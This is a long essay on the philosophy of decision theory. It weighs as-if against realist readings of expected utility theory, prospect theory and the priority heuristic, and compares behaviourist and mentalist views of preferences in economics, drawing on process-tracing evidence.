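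The models are harder to tell apart than the table suggests. If we raise amounts to the power of 0.7 instead of taking square roots, expected utility theory also predicts that she will turn down £30, because she now gambles whenever the certain sum is below about £37, almost exactly the switching point that cumulative prospect theory predicts. The heuristic can also make the same predictions as expected utility theory. Its inventors don't intend it for easy choices, such as those in which one option pays at least twice as much on average as the other. In those, people simply take the option that pays more on average. So she takes this gamble when the certain sum is below £25 and refuses it when the sum is above £25, and expected utility theory with square roots predicts the same. *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice can mimic predictions of utility-stage models* (2015) describes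 another rule, on which people find the attribute that varies most between the options and take whichever option is better on it. People who follow this rule don't compute utilities, yet under many conditions their choices look as if they did.

Some patterns of choice are harder for expected utility theory and cumulative prospect theory to imitate. In 1969 Tversky offered people pairs of gambles that ranged in small steps from a 29% chance of $5 to a 46% chance of $4. Most people chose the larger prize when the two gambles were neighbours in this range. But when the pair was the two gambles at the ends, 63% of choices went to the $4 gamble, so the majority preferences formed a circle. People using the priority heuristic should choose this way. They decide between neighbouring gambles by the prize, because the chances of winning differ by less than 10 percentage points, and between the end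 gambles by the chance of winning, because the difference is 17 points. The two theories can't produce this circle because each assigns every gamble a single value, which ranks the gambles in a consistent order.

The heuristic also predicts the popular answers to Allais's choices. In the first choice, the worst outcomes differ by $500,000, which is more than a tenth of the largest prize, $2.5 million, so the heuristic predicts that people will take the certain sum. In the second, both worst outcomes are nothing and their chances differ by only one percentage point, so it predicts that people will choose the bigger prize. Cumulative prospect theory can fit both answers with suitable parameters, but it gets the first choice wrong with the 1992 parameters.

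Brandstätter and colleagues tested the priority heuristic on 260 problems from four earlier studies. It predicted the majority's choice in 87% of them, against 77% for cumulative prospect theory with parameters taken from other sets of problems. It did badly when one option paid far more on average than the other. Later researchers have also found that cumulative prospect theory is better at predicting individuals' choices, as opposed to the majority's.

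### Moscati's argument

Moscati thinks all three theories are best understood as as-if models, and he sees nothing wrong with that. Few economists would dispute this view of expected utility theory, but it is controversial for the other two, whose advocates usually present them as process models.

Moscati first doubts that people can do the calculations that expected utility theory describes. A person would have to imagine every possible outcome, put a number on how much she would enjoy it, and then work out the expected utility of every option. The sizes of the gaps between these numbers would matter, as well as their order. We don't notice ourselves doing this when we choose between risky options, and psychologists have found that ordinary people struggle with much simpler calculations. Cumulative prospect theory requires even more, because the chooser must also turn cumulative probabilities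 into weights and subtract one weight from another, which Moscati says even experts find difficult.

This objection is stronger for some choices than for others. The colleague needs very little arithmetic to compare £40 with an even chance of £100, and a rough estimate might be good enough. She seems much less likely to manage the calculation for a lottery with twenty different prizes.

He also objects that to turn a 50% chance into a decision weight of 0.42, the colleague must know that the chance is 50%, so she would be basing her decision on a figure she knows to be distorted. This objection is less convincing, because people who have measured two lines and found them equal can still see one as longer. She might likewise know that the chance is 50% and still respond to it as if it were smaller.

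Theorists can avoid assuming that people do the arithmetic if they start from preferences. In the version of expected utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, the chooser ranks the available lotteries and takes the one she likes best. The theorist works out the utilities afterwards, and they play no part in her decision. Cumulative prospect theory also has a preference-based version.

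Moscati's second premise is that real people's preferences are often not suited to this role. A ranking has a top only if it has no gaps or loops, but people overlook options, can't make up their minds, and sometimes choose in circles, as Tversky's subjects did. The ranking also has to be stable. Moscati grants that preferences between lotteries are fairly stable over time, but they vary with the setting and with how researchers elicit them. People seem more averse to risk when insuring their homes than when insuring their cars. Adding an option to a menu can change which of the others they prefer. Two methods of measuring preference that ought to agree can produce opposite rankings of the same two lotteries.

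Even the stability of people's choices over time may be modest. In *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and colleagues, 2013), 40 students chose between gambles on a computer and repeated some of the choices on paper about 45 minutes later. The average correlation between a student's two sets of answers was only 0.26. The researchers warn that this estimate is rough because they repeated only some of the problems and changed the format.

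These findings show that people don't have the preferences the theory assigns them, but people may still have other preferences. A realist can treat the theory's complete and stable preferences as an idealisation of those.

Moscati gets from idealisation to possible fiction by adding that other researchers explain risky choices without mentioning preferences. Gigerenzer's school uses heuristics, and psychologists use intelligence, personality traits and passing emotions. All these approaches are respectable, and he thinks we can't currently tell which of them describes what is really in people's minds. He makes the same point against the realist accounts of decision models given by Dietrich and List and by the philosopher Uskali Mäki. But the approaches may conflict less than he supposes. An anxious person may prefer the £40 because she is anxious, in which case the trait explains her preference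 rather than replacing it. The conflict is sharper between cumulative prospect theory and the priority heuristic, because the colleague can't have chosen the £40 both by weighing the probabilities and by ignoring them.

The third premise concerns the heuristic itself, which applies only to hard choices. It therefore seems that the colleague must first find out whether her choice is hard. She would have to check that neither option is at least as good as the other in every respect, work out that the gamble pays £50 on average, and see that £50 is less than twice £40. The heuristic was supposed to spare her this kind of calculation. She would then still have to take a tenth of the largest prize and compare differences with it. Moscati adds that people using the heuristic would ignore all outcomes between the worst and the best, whereas experiments suggest that people take some notice of them.

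Brandstätter and colleagues had anticipated the complaint about prior checks. They suggested that people needn't calculate any averages, because they could glance over the options and use the heuristic only if no difference is much larger than the others. This is a reasonable answer, but it leaves "much larger" undefined, and Pachur and colleagues later left this initial step out of their tests because there was no evidence about how people carry it out. According to *Testing the Generalizability of the Priority Heuristic to Two-Stage Decision Making Tasks* (2025), earlier work had also never formally defined the "minimum" and "maximum" outcomes for gambles that mix gains and losses. So the heuristic is an unfinished process model. The complaint that it is too demanding is less convincing, at least for our example, where taking a tenth of £100 is easy.

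Moscati admits that its steps are less taxing than those of the other theories, and that some heuristics are simpler still. The minimax rule, for instance, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is better. But simple rules tend to predict poorly. In the contest over 260 problems, minimax was right 49% of the time, about as often as guessing would be.

### Could the calculations be unconscious?

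A defender of cumulative prospect theory could say that the colleague does weight and add, but unconsciously. Moscati replies that this is only a roundabout way of calling the theory an as-if model. Nobody can observe an unconscious calculation by introspection, he argues, so the only support for it is indirect evidence from how well the theory accounts for choices. As-if models are supported in the same way. He thinks it would be more straightforward to say that the calculation takes place in the theorist's conscious mind.

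Introspection is poor evidence on this question, because the colleague won't notice a calculation whether it is unconscious or doesn't happen at all. Moscati is right that her experience gives the theory no support. He also says that introspection counts against these processes, but it counts only against conscious ones.

Poor mental arithmetic isn't much better as evidence. We locate a sound partly from the difference between its arrival times at our two ears, which is less than a thousandth of a second, even though hardly anyone could do the geometry on paper. Consciously doing sums with written numbers is a recent and laborious human skill, and it may tell us little about what the brain does with quantities in general.

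Arithmetic might still matter in this case, because the experimenter gives the probabilities and prizes as numerals that people have to understand. *Attentional dynamics of evidence accumulation explain why more numerate people make better decisions under risk* (2024) reports an eye-tracking study of 80 people who each made 100 choices. It links more numerate people's better decisions to how they direct their attention and build up evidence, so skill with numbers does seem to affect the process. But the process could still be unconscious, and work better when the numbers going into it mean more to the person.

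The weakest part of Moscati's reply is his claim that only choices could support an unconscious mechanism. If the colleague really combines each prize with its probability, even unconsciously, she has to take in both, and this should affect where she looks and how long she takes. Friedman and Savage said that psychologists' findings had no bearing on whether their theory was valid. Unlike an as-if view, the claim that people weight prizes unconsciously could be false even if it predicted every choice correctly, so its supporters can't dismiss those findings as irrelevant.

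### Where people look and how long they take

Researchers have looked for traces of all three mechanisms. Taken literally, expected utility theory and cumulative prospect theory require people to multiply each prize by its probability. People who do this should move their eyes mostly between a prize and its probability, and they should use all the information every time. People who follow the priority heuristic should compare the gambles one feature at a time and stop as soon as a difference is large enough.

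Brandstätter and colleagues tested the stopping rule by timing 121 students as they chose between gambles. For gambles with two outcomes, the students took a median of 9.3 seconds when the heuristic required one comparison and 10.1 seconds when it required three. For gambles with five outcomes, the medians were 10.3 and 11.8 seconds. These differences were in the direction the rule predicts, but they were weaker and not statistically significant for losses and for gambles whose average payoffs were far apart.

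Pachur and colleagues, who include all three inventors of the heuristic, hid the prizes and probabilities behind boxes on a screen and recorded which boxes people clicked. About a quarter of the moves went from a feature of one gamble to the same feature of the other. The researchers had calculated that this share would be 14% if people multiplied and added, and between 25% and 33% if they used the heuristic. But how often people opened the boxes fitted neither theory well. People looked at the best outcomes slightly more than the worst, although the heuristic puts the worst first, and they opened slightly fewer boxes when the heuristic required more comparisons.

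In a second experiment, the researchers picked problems on which the heuristic and cumulative prospect theory predicted opposite choices. When the gambles had similar average payoffs, the heuristic correctly predicted 62% of individual choices and cumulative prospect theory 38%. When one gamble paid five or six times as much as the other, the heuristic predicted 25% correctly and cumulative prospect theory 75%. People also moved more between the two gambles when the choice was hard. The researchers conclude that people may have several strategies and switch between them. This would explain why neither theory predicts better on all problems, but it also makes the heuristic harder to refute until someone specifies when people switch.

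Screen layout may also affect how people search. Other experiments found that people searched mainly within each gamble, and Pachur and colleagues suspect this was because the screens drew a line between the gambles or grouped each prize with its probability. In one of these experiments, Fiedler and Glöckner (2012), in *The Dynamics of Decision Making in Risky Choice*, tracked people's eyes. They found that people also paid more attention to an outcome the larger and more probable it was, which looks more like weighting than like a fixed order of comparisons. About two-thirds of the way through a decision, people's attention shifted towards the gamble they would end up choosing.

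Stewart, Hermens and Matthews (2015) recorded the eye movements of 48 people as they each made 75 simple choices between gambles. They concluded in *Eye Movements in Risky Choice* that the results fitted neither prospect theory nor the priority heuristic. The pattern of eye movements hardly changed during a choice or from one choice to the next. People looked around more when the options were similar, and they tended to choose the gamble they had looked at more, whatever the probabilities and payoffs. Earlier studies had found that close choices take longer. Expected utility theory, read literally, doesn't easily explain this, because multiplying 0.5 by 10 takes no longer when the other option is worth 4.9 than when it is worth 2. A defender could say that comparing the totals is the slow part, but would then have to explain how people compare them.

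Those studies also found that each look typically lasted about a fifth of a second, which is too short for deliberate calculation. This is good evidence against conscious multiplying and adding, but it does not rule out unconscious calculation, which could be fast and automatic.

Many psychologists now prefer models in which people gradually gather evidence for each option until one is far enough ahead. These models easily explain why close choices take longer, and they allow for the effects of attention, which none of our three theories does. Le Pelley and Newell (2026), in *Exploiting the dynamics of gaze to modulate the evaluation of risky prospects*, manipulated gaze in two experiments with 217 people. When the procedure biased gaze towards the risky option, people on average treated 100 points for certain as equivalent to a 50% chance of 266 points. When it biased gaze towards the safe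 option, the equivalent was a 50% chance of 283 points.

The effect is small, but it shows how an as-if model can mislead someone who reads it too literally. Fitting utility functions of the form x^a to these averages gives an exponent of about 0.71 in the first case and 0.67 in the second. The points would seem to have changed in value to people, when the experimenters had only changed where people looked. *The formation of preference in risky choice* (2019) raises a similar doubt about cumulative prospect theory. The paper fits that theory and a process model to the same people and finds that the two measures of utility curvature are closely related but not equal. It suggests that the measure from prospect theory may mix several factors.

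The process evidence supports much of Moscati's conclusion better than his appeals to introspection and arithmetic do. None of the three theories, read literally, describes well what people do while they choose. But the evidence also undermines his claim that only choices can support a hidden mechanism, since researchers are using eye movements and timing to decide between such mechanisms. He limits his view to current theories and allows that neuroscience or something else might eventually justify a realist account. Some researchers are already more confident. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making and intersystem competition* (2026) defends the view that value really is a common currency, and considers whether some heuristics are counterexamples.

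An as-if model also differs from a process model that has turned out to be wrong. The priority heuristic was proposed and tested as an account of the steps people take when they choose, and the order in which they take them. If that account is wrong, economists can still use the heuristic to predict choices, but they will then be treating it as an as-if model, which is a weaker interpretation than the original one.

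### Can a fictional mechanism explain a choice?

Moscati thinks that decision theorists want both to predict people's choices and to know why people make them. He rejects traditional instrumentalism, which treats theories merely as useful tools, because it leaves out the second aim. Unlike behaviourists, he sees nothing wrong with using preferences, beliefs or emotions in a theory. He calls his position "as-if mentalism".

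On a popular account, we explain something by identifying the mechanism that produces it, including its parts and how they interact. Moscati accepts this but doesn't require the mechanism to exist. For him, a mechanism in a model explains a choice if it generates that choice in a simple way and the theory succeeds in describing, predicting or influencing what people do. The theory may succeed for reasons that the theorists who built it never imagined. Such a mechanism helps theorists organise their thinking and work out what would happen if something changed. They can also use it to find ways to influence people, or to repair the model when it fails.

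Suppose we want the colleague to take the gamble, and we can raise the prize but not lower the certain £40. With square-root utility, the prize has to exceed £160, because each extra pound adds less utility than the last. Under cumulative prospect theory, about £107 is enough, because the value of each extra pound falls only slightly and the main obstacle is that she treats a 50% chance as if it were 42%. Under the priority heuristic, she changes her mind at £160, when the gamble pays twice as much on average as the certain sum and she no longer needs the heuristic. We can work out these predictions without believing anything about what happens in her head. If she accepts at £110, we have a reason to prefer cumulative prospect theory.

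Realists will object that a false account of a choice doesn't explain it. Perhaps the colleague took the £40 because her train ticket home costs exactly that and she has no other money. All three theories predicted her choice, but none of them gives her reason for it. Moscati replies that this makes the dispute one about the word "explanation". He is willing to call his own mechanisms "stories" instead, provided realists agree that stories can serve the same purpose.

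But explaining her refusal by her attitude to risk would lead us to keep raising the prize, perhaps to £200, and she would keep refusing because she would still have a 50% chance of being stranded. Lending her the fare would change her mind at once, but nothing in the three theories would lead us to think of it.

Moscati could answer that the theory has now made a false prediction, and that we should replace the story with a better one. That is true, but we would have found out only after the prediction failed. A realist who had asked what she needed the money for could have predicted her refusal. We can reasonably rely on a fictional mechanism for changes like those it has already been tested on, but when we try something new, we need some reason to think the mechanism resembles what actually motivates her.

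## The case that beliefs and preferences are real

An economist who keeps raising the prize when the colleague only needs her train fare has ignored what she wants the money for. Some economists think that ignoring such things is part of what makes economics a separate science. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, defend an uncompromising version of this view. Dietrich and List find three claims in it:

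- Choices are the only evidence that economists should use to test their theories.
- The content of a theory consists entirely of its implications for choice, so if two theories have the same implications, they are the same theory.
- An economic theory should represent people's choices, ideally as the maximisation of some quantity.

### Revealed preference

These claims originate in revealed preference theory, which Paul Samuelson began in 1938. Economists at the time used preferences or utility to explain what consumers buy, and Samuelson wanted to manage without either. He relied instead on a condition for purchases, now called the weak axiom. Under this condition, someone who picks one bundle of goods when she could have had a second doesn't pick the second when she could have had the first.

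Suppose coffee costs £2 and cake £3 one week, and the colleague buys four coffees and one cake for £11. She could have bought two coffees and two cakes for £10. The next week coffee falls to £1, and she buys two coffees and two cakes for £8, although four coffees and one cake would have cost £7. Her purchases violate the weak axiom, and we can see this from her receipts and the price list without asking what she wanted.

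*The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) describes two later results. In 1950, Hendrik Houthakker showed that further conditions on choices give the same implications for demand as utility theory. In 1967, Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite set of purchases. Economists still use these results to fit a utility function to observed choices and predict others.

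This leaves open what a preference is. The word "revealed" suggests that choices are evidence of something else, and Dietrich and List point out that an economist can accept only choices as evidence and still believe that mental states cause those choices. The more radical view, which they attribute to Gul and Pesendorfer, is that economists shouldn't treat anything beyond the choices as real. Historians disagree about whether Samuelson ever held this view.

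### Why leave the mind out?

Gul and Pesendorfer can accept that the colleague wants things, because their argument is about which facts economists need. Harrison and Ross (2010) say in *The Methodologies of Neuroeconomics* that Gul and Pesendorfer accept variables that affect what a person chooses, but not variables that affect only how she chooses it. If the café raises its price, an economist wants to know how many fewer cups it will sell. Some customers will work out what they can afford and others will react on instinct, but the forecast may be the same either way.

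Like Friedman and Savage, they think a standard economic theory is not a claim about how people reach their decisions, so brain research can't refute it. Psychology can still inspire new theories, and surprising choices in an experiment are evidence against old ones. In a passage quoted by the economics blog Noahpinion (2015), they object to using neuroscience directly "to reject standard economic models or to question economic constructs".

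Their approach can handle more psychology than the word "mindless" suggests. In 2001 they published a model of temptation that they based on choices between menus. Suppose the colleague avoids a café that sells coffee and cake, and goes to one that sells only coffee. The model gives each item x a utility u(x) and a temptation value v(x), and the value of a menu M is

U(M) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(x)

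where each maximum ranges over the items on the menu. If coffee has a utility of 10 and no temptation value, and cake has a utility of 6 and a temptation value of 3, then

U(coffee only) = 10 − 0 = 10  
U(coffee and cake) = 10 − 3 = 7

She would order coffee in either café, but the model subtracts 3 for resisting the cake. On a strict revealed preference reading, this 3 only helps to represent her preference for the shorter menu, and doesn't measure a struggle in her head. Harrison and Ross describe the model as a serious rival to theories in which several agents compete inside one person, but think the data are too limited to decide between them.

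Harrison and Ross are less persuaded by the general ban on psychological variables. Gul and Pesendorfer allow economists to use interest rates, which also summarise a process, namely other people's trading. The ban therefore seems to apply only to processes inside the head, which Harrison and Ross call a mere prejudice. Schipper (2009), in *How mindless is standard economics really?*, adds that standard economics already uses evidence other than choices, because some of its content cannot be revealed by any general choice procedure.

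### Four misconceptions

Dietrich and List think that Gul and Pesendorfer are repeating the claims of earlier behaviourists in psychology and philosophy. Psychologists and linguists largely abandoned behaviourism after Noam Chomsky attacked it in 1959, partly because it could not explain how children learn to speak. Dietrich and List trace its survival in economics to four misconceptions.

The evidence available to a science can change. Physicists could not detect the Higgs boson for decades, and then they could. Economists may once have had little but choices to go on, but they can now also use what people say and measurements of their bodies and brains. Dietrich and List concede that economists could coherently restrict themselves to choices just to separate their field from psychology, but they find this restriction arbitrary.

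Another mistake is to confuse what a theory is about with the evidence for it. Archaeologists dig up broken pots, but their theories are about how people lived. So even if economists could study only choices, their theories could still be about preferences.

It is also a mistake to infer that something doesn't exist because we can't observe it, as the example of electrons shows. Occam's razor is a reason not to posit more things than we need, but it is not a reason to posit fewer.

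The last claim is that people must be maximising something. Immanuel Kant thought that space had to be Euclidean, but Einstein's general theory of relativity showed that it isn't. Whether people maximise anything is likewise a question for research. Herbert Simon proposed that people settle for an option they consider good enough. He may have been wrong, but his theory isn't wrong just because it doesn't describe people as maximising something.

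These points are strong objections to general rules about what a theory may contain, but weaker objections to the argument for a division of labour. An economist who forecasts the café's sales could accept all four corrections and still find that interviews and brain scans don't improve the forecast. Dietrich and List also present the inference from "unobservable" to "unreal" only as one way someone might reach Gul and Pesendorfer's view. Harrison and Ross report a different reason for that view.

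### From a good theory to a real state

Dietrich and List also have a positive argument for mentalism. It rests on the idea that a theory is committed to whatever has to exist for the theory to be true. The standard theory of particle physics, for example, was committed to the Higgs boson long before anyone detected it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Our best theories of economic decisions are committed to things that play the role of preferences or beliefs.
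2. In any normal science, we should provisionally accept whatever our best theories are committed to, unless we have independent reasons to doubt those theories.
3. Economics is a normal science.
4. So we should provisionally accept that these things are real.

They say that once someone accepts a theory, it is unnecessary to ask whether the things it posits really exist. The argument applies only to economics as a description of choice, not to the normative uses for which Okasha prefers behaviourism.

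The argument still needs a reason to think that things that play the role of preferences are mental states. Preferences have the role of motivating actions, and beliefs have the role of representing the world from the person's point of view. Functionalists hold that any state that plays the role of a given kind of mental state is a mental state of that kind, whatever it is made of. Dietrich and List need only the weaker claim that playing the role is good evidence of being such a state.

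The second premise needs some restriction. The one-locus model assumes an infinite population, but no biologist concludes from its success that there are infinitely many moths. Dietrich and List would presumably call the infinite population a simplification, as they do when a theory represents people's preferences as tidier than they are. That is sensible, but we then need a way to tell the simplifications from the parts we should believe in. Biologists can check whether there is a gene for wing colour by studying moths, but they couldn't establish this from the model's success alone.

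The exception for independent doubts also matters more than Dietrich and List allow. They suspect that few economists would want to reject mentalism by rejecting their own best theories. But an economist can think a theory predicts choices very well and still doubt that it describes the mind, and the evidence from eye movements and timing gives her reasons for doubt.

### Why not brain processes?

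Some radical neuroeconomists hope to replace preferences and beliefs with brain processes. Like Gul and Pesendorfer, Dietrich and List oppose this. They accept that the physical facts determine all the others, including what people think and want, but deny that the best explanation of everything must therefore be physical.

One example is a cat that comes into the kitchen while its owner is preparing food. We can explain this by saying that the cat wants to eat and believes there is food in the kitchen, but we would fail if we tried to trace the signals from its nose through its brain to its legs. If the cat then smells food in the living room, we can easily predict that it will go there instead, whereas revising the neural explanation would be hopeless. Similarly, when installing a program makes a computer crash, we look for a faulty setting before we study the electrons in its chips.

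Dietrich and List think Gul and Pesendorfer have confused the mind with the brain, and have really argued for a "brainless economics". Dietrich and List would still use brain data to choose between rival theories of what people think and want.

The cat example shows that beliefs and desires belong to a useful level of description. Dennett, whom Dietrich and List cite here, would agree, and he thinks beliefs are about as real as centres of gravity. Dietrich and List defend a stronger realism, and to get there from usefulness they still need the premise that we should accept what our best theories posit.

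### The guest and the apples

They also say that mentalism makes a practical difference, and borrow an example from Amartya Sen. A dinner guest offered a large, a medium and a small apple takes the medium one. When he is offered only the medium and the small apple, he takes the small one. No ranking of the three apples fits both choices, but calling him irrational would be a poor explanation, because he may be avoiding the largest apple available out of politeness.

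Suppose we also consider the theory that he is on a diet and never takes the largest portion. The two theories agree about everything we have seen, but not about what we would find if we looked further:

| Situation | Polite guest | Dieting guest |
|---|---|---|
| Large, medium and small apples | Takes the medium one | Takes the medium one |
| Medium and small apples | Takes the small one | Takes the small one |
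| We ask him why, and he answers honestly | Mentions manners | Mentions his diet |
| He chooses from all three apples when alone | Takes the large one | Takes the medium one |
| He chooses an apple for his horse in front of the other guests | Leaves the large one | Takes the large one |

Response times might also help distinguish politeness from dieting. A polite guest may hesitate longer when more people are waiting for the plate, but a dieter has no obvious reason to.

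Gul and Pesendorfer could accept the tests with the horse and the empty room, because both produce choices. They would say the two theories were never equivalent. To refute their claim about content, we would need theories that predict the same choice in every possible situation and differ only about what the guest thinks or would say. Gul and Pesendorfer might even count the guest's answer to our question as a choice, but then they would have to allow verbal reports as evidence.

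The practical difference is therefore mainly in what researchers look for. A mentalist who has seen both dinners thinks there is already a fact about why the guest left the large apple, and so has a reason to invent the test with the horse, while an economist who only wants to predict what the guest will take at the next dinner has no such reason.

### Which theory is the best one?

Moscati points out that there are several respectable accounts of risky choice. This is an objection here because it leaves us with no single best theory whose commitments we could accept. The version of expected utility theory that starts from preferences posits preferences between gambles, while the priority heuristic instead posits rules for comparing prizes and chances. We would contradict ourselves if we accepted both sets of commitments.

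He compares the situation to quantum physics, where several accounts of the unobservable world fit what physicists observe and sweeping changes are easy to imagine. He doesn't automatically extend his doubts to other sciences. His "as-if mentalism" still lets economists use mental terms. *Psychological Narratives in Decision Theory* (Moscati, 2025) applies this view to the psychological stories that accompany nine models developed since the late 1970s, and adds that these stories make the models seem more valid than they would otherwise.

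The rival theories have more in common than his objection suggests. When the colleague chooses between £40 and an even chance of £100, expected utility theory, cumulative prospect theory and the priority heuristic all assume that she wants more money rather than less and takes in at least some of the offer. Dietrich and List could ask us to accept only what the serious rivals share. We would then accept that she wants money and has some beliefs about the offer, but not that she has decision weights or, perhaps, a ranking of gambles. This is less than Dietrich and List wanted to establish, though it may be all that her friends mean when they say she wanted the money.

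Mäki calls his view minimal realism. It requires only a chance that the things a theory posits exist, and it lets scientists suspend judgement for as long as they like, so it doesn't depend on finding a best theory. He also thinks that false assumptions can help a realist. By assuming other influences away, a modeller can isolate one mechanism, and the model captures a significant truth if the same mechanism operates in the real world. For example, an economist might describe an imaginary woman who cares only about money and risk. Nobody is like that, but a real colleague may dislike risk in the same way, while also worrying about how to get home.

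Moscati agrees with much of this but thinks the minimal part sounds more like antirealism. His main objection is that modellers can't isolate a mechanism unless they already know roughly what it is, and in decision theory they are trying to find that out.

He is right that describing an imaginary mechanism does not yet isolate a real one, but a modeller can guess first and check afterwards. Suppose we give the colleague her fare home and repeat the offer. If she still turns down the gamble, it becomes more likely that she dislikes risk. If she now accepts it, we should look for another explanation of her first answer. Mäki's view seems defensible as long as realists treat the isolated mechanism as a hypothesis until they have tested it in some such way.

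### Guala on people, committees and crabs

In *Preferences*, Guala rejects both behaviourism and mentalism. In his example, Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but goes to Bella Napoli because he believes Pizza Vesuvio is closed. Vince goes to Bella Napoli because he prefers it. They make the same choice with different preferences, so a preference can't simply be a choice. An economist can take Tony's belief into account, but only by using the kind of unobservable state that behaviourists wanted to avoid. Inferring the belief from his behaviour doesn't help, because she would need to know his preference to do so.

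Guala proposes instead that preferences are dispositions, like the tendency of salt to dissolve in water. To prefer something is to be disposed to choose it, given certain beliefs. We can know that someone has such a disposition without knowing what produces it, and different things may produce it at different times. After getting food poisoning, Tony refuses pepperoni pizza on three occasions, first because his stomach turns, then because he remembers being ill, and finally out of habit. On Guala's view, Tony has the same preference each time.

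In other cases the cause isn't psychological at all. Imagine a buyer who is comparing three cars and a committee of three that is comparing three job candidates, with these rankings from best to worst:

| Car buyer | Committee | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort | First member | X, Y, Z |
| Speed | Second member | Z, X, Y |
| Price | Third member | Y, Z, X |

A buyer compares cars two at a time and picks the one that wins on most attributes. A committee compares candidates two at a time by majority vote. Both choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. The buyer's choices are circular because she is saving mental effort, so presenting the cars differently may help. The committee's are circular because of its voting procedure, which it needs to replace.

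Economists and biologists attribute preferences to committees, households and even hermit crabs, which are more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one when researchers give them electric shocks. Guala therefore thinks preferences are real and explain behaviour but needn't be mental. He leaves the study of what underlies them to different fields, with "sociology for committees, engineering for robots, and psychology for humans".

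Functionalists can reply that committees have mental states too, and List and Philip Pettit have defended a similar view. Guala answers that this view would be of little use to scientists unless a single science of the mental could explain the preferences of people, committees and crabs, which he thinks unlikely. He is much closer to Dietrich and List on human preferences, since he accepts that what lies behind them is mainly psychological.

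Still, many realists want more than a disposition. Suppose one colleague goes to the café out of habit and another goes because she wants coffee. They might seem to share a preference, but if the office installed an espresso machine, only the one who wants coffee would stay in. So we can't say which disposition someone has until we specify how she would choose in a good range of circumstances, and our best guide to that is often what produces her choices.

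### Ross on markets and their rules

Don Ross has more sympathy for behaviourism. He and Glenn Harrison recommend a "judicious dash" of it, because they think much of what makes economic behaviour look rational is outside people's heads. They imagine an investor who must decide how often to trade her shares. An economist might model her as gathering data on prices and calculating the best rate. In fact she notices what brokers charge and how much other people earn, and corrects her mistakes as she goes. Other investors may learn in different ways and still trade at about the same rate. A psychologist who followed her for years could predict her behaviour more exactly, but the economist might make better predictions about investors in general.

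Harrison and Ross also cite simulations that Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder published in 1993. The artificial traders made random offers but could not trade at a loss. The simulated markets were about as efficient as markets with human traders, which suggests that the efficiency came from the rules of trading.

This is a problem for Dietrich and List's argument. If economists can successfully describe such a market as though its traders were maximising their profits, that success is no evidence that any trader has the preferences and beliefs in the theory. A theory about a market may be among our best and still reveal little about minds. The problem is smaller for someone's choice between coffee and tea, because market rules don't produce that choice.

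Harrison and Ross think economists sometimes have to take psychology into account. They report that in research on how people discount future rewards, the most successful models allow for differences between people and include a few variables about how they decide, but only as many as the data can support. These results don't support Gul and Pesendorfer, who write as if psychological differences between people were just noise, or the many behavioural economists who write as if everyone had the same biases.

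### Coffee, tea and an important meeting

Thoma has defended the behavioural reading with a different argument. Suppose the colleague drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To give her consistent preferences, an economist has to describe her options in detail, such as coffee on a quiet day or tea before an important meeting. Her desires, for the taste of coffee and for calm, are much simpler. Thoma sees little evidence that people usually rank the detailed options as well. The desires may be real, but the preferences in the theory don't resemble them.

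Daniel Hausman, a leading mentalist, holds that preferences are overall evaluations that take into account everything the person considers relevant. In *Reply to Hausman* (2023), Thoma notes that he concedes that the constraints of decision theory are idealisations. Dietrich and List could concede this too, but it wouldn't remove her worry that people seldom form such evaluations in the first place.

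Beck replies that functionalists can identify the preference with the whole mechanism that leads the colleague to coffee on quiet days and tea before meetings, including the parts she isn't aware of. The preference needn't resemble an everyday desire. Thoma anticipates this reply and thinks it doesn't help, because we would still only be saying that she chose coffee because she preferred it. Beck agrees that economists are bad at explaining single choices, but thinks they do better with large sets of them. If we have watched the colleague only on quiet days, a utility function that always ranks coffee above tea fits everything we have seen, but it is wrong about the mechanism, which would lead her to tea before a meeting.

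Behaviourists can say something very similar. If a preference is a pattern in what she would choose as well as what she has chosen, the pattern already includes the tea. So Beck's example works only against behaviourists who confine themselves to actual choices.

Beck's argument about how to describe the colleague's options is harder to answer. In another paper, Thoma suggests that economists can take account of people's beliefs without taking a view on their motives, by mentioning a feature of the situation whenever the person would choose differently if she believed it was absent. The description then includes the meeting but not the colour of the cup. But Beck asks why the colleague's belief about the meeting should change what she drinks when her belief about the cup's colour does not. The obvious answer is that she cares about being calm in the meeting and not about the colour of the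 cup.

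## Models of how people ought to reason

Suppose Yasho is more confident that Sonya is both a political activist and an accountant than that she is an accountant. Anyone who is both is an accountant, so the first claim can't be more likely than the second. If we use probability theory to predict what Yasho believes, our prediction is wrong, but if we use it to say what he ought to believe, the mistake is Yasho's.

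If a model is meant to explain or predict choices, a mismatch between the model and what a person chooses counts against the model, or at least against that use of it. If a theory is meant to give advice, the mismatch may instead mean that the person made a mistake. Savage reasoned this way when he decided that his own answers to Allais's choice problems were wrong. But nothing could count against a theory if its defenders could blame people for every mismatch.

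In *Normative Formal Epistemology as Modelling*, Roussos (2021) argues that theories of rational belief such as Bayesianism are best understood as models. Bayesianism represents people's beliefs by probabilities and gives rules for how these ought to fit together and change. Roussos introduces it with the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's example of Yasho.

For Roussos, a model is normative if someone uses it for a normative purpose. An architect's model may at first represent a planned building, and builders may later use it, unchanged, as instructions. Similarly, an economist can use expected utility theory to predict what people buy, and a philosopher can use the same equations to judge whether they chose well.

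Economists and philosophers may defend the same false assumption differently. An economist might assume that preferences are transitive because the exceptions make little difference, because she is only studying cases without exceptions, or because the model would otherwise be too complicated. A philosopher can add that preferences ought to be transitive. Roussos thinks economists are confused if they give that reason while claiming to describe people, since they need the assumption to be roughly true.

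Some false assumptions in a normative model are there only for convenience. Roussos compares such a model to a caricature of Churchill as a bulldog, from which we are meant to gather that he was pugnacious, but not that he had four legs. Users of the model therefore need something like the key to a map to tell them which features of the ideal reasoner real people ought to have.

### Confidence with gaps

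The usual Bayesian model gives a person a precise degree of belief in every claim, so she can compare any two. Suppose she thinks rain is less likely than the café having coffee, but more likely than her train being late. Transitivity seems to require her to think coffee is more likely than a late train. But she may never have compared those two, and it seems harsh to call her irrational for that.

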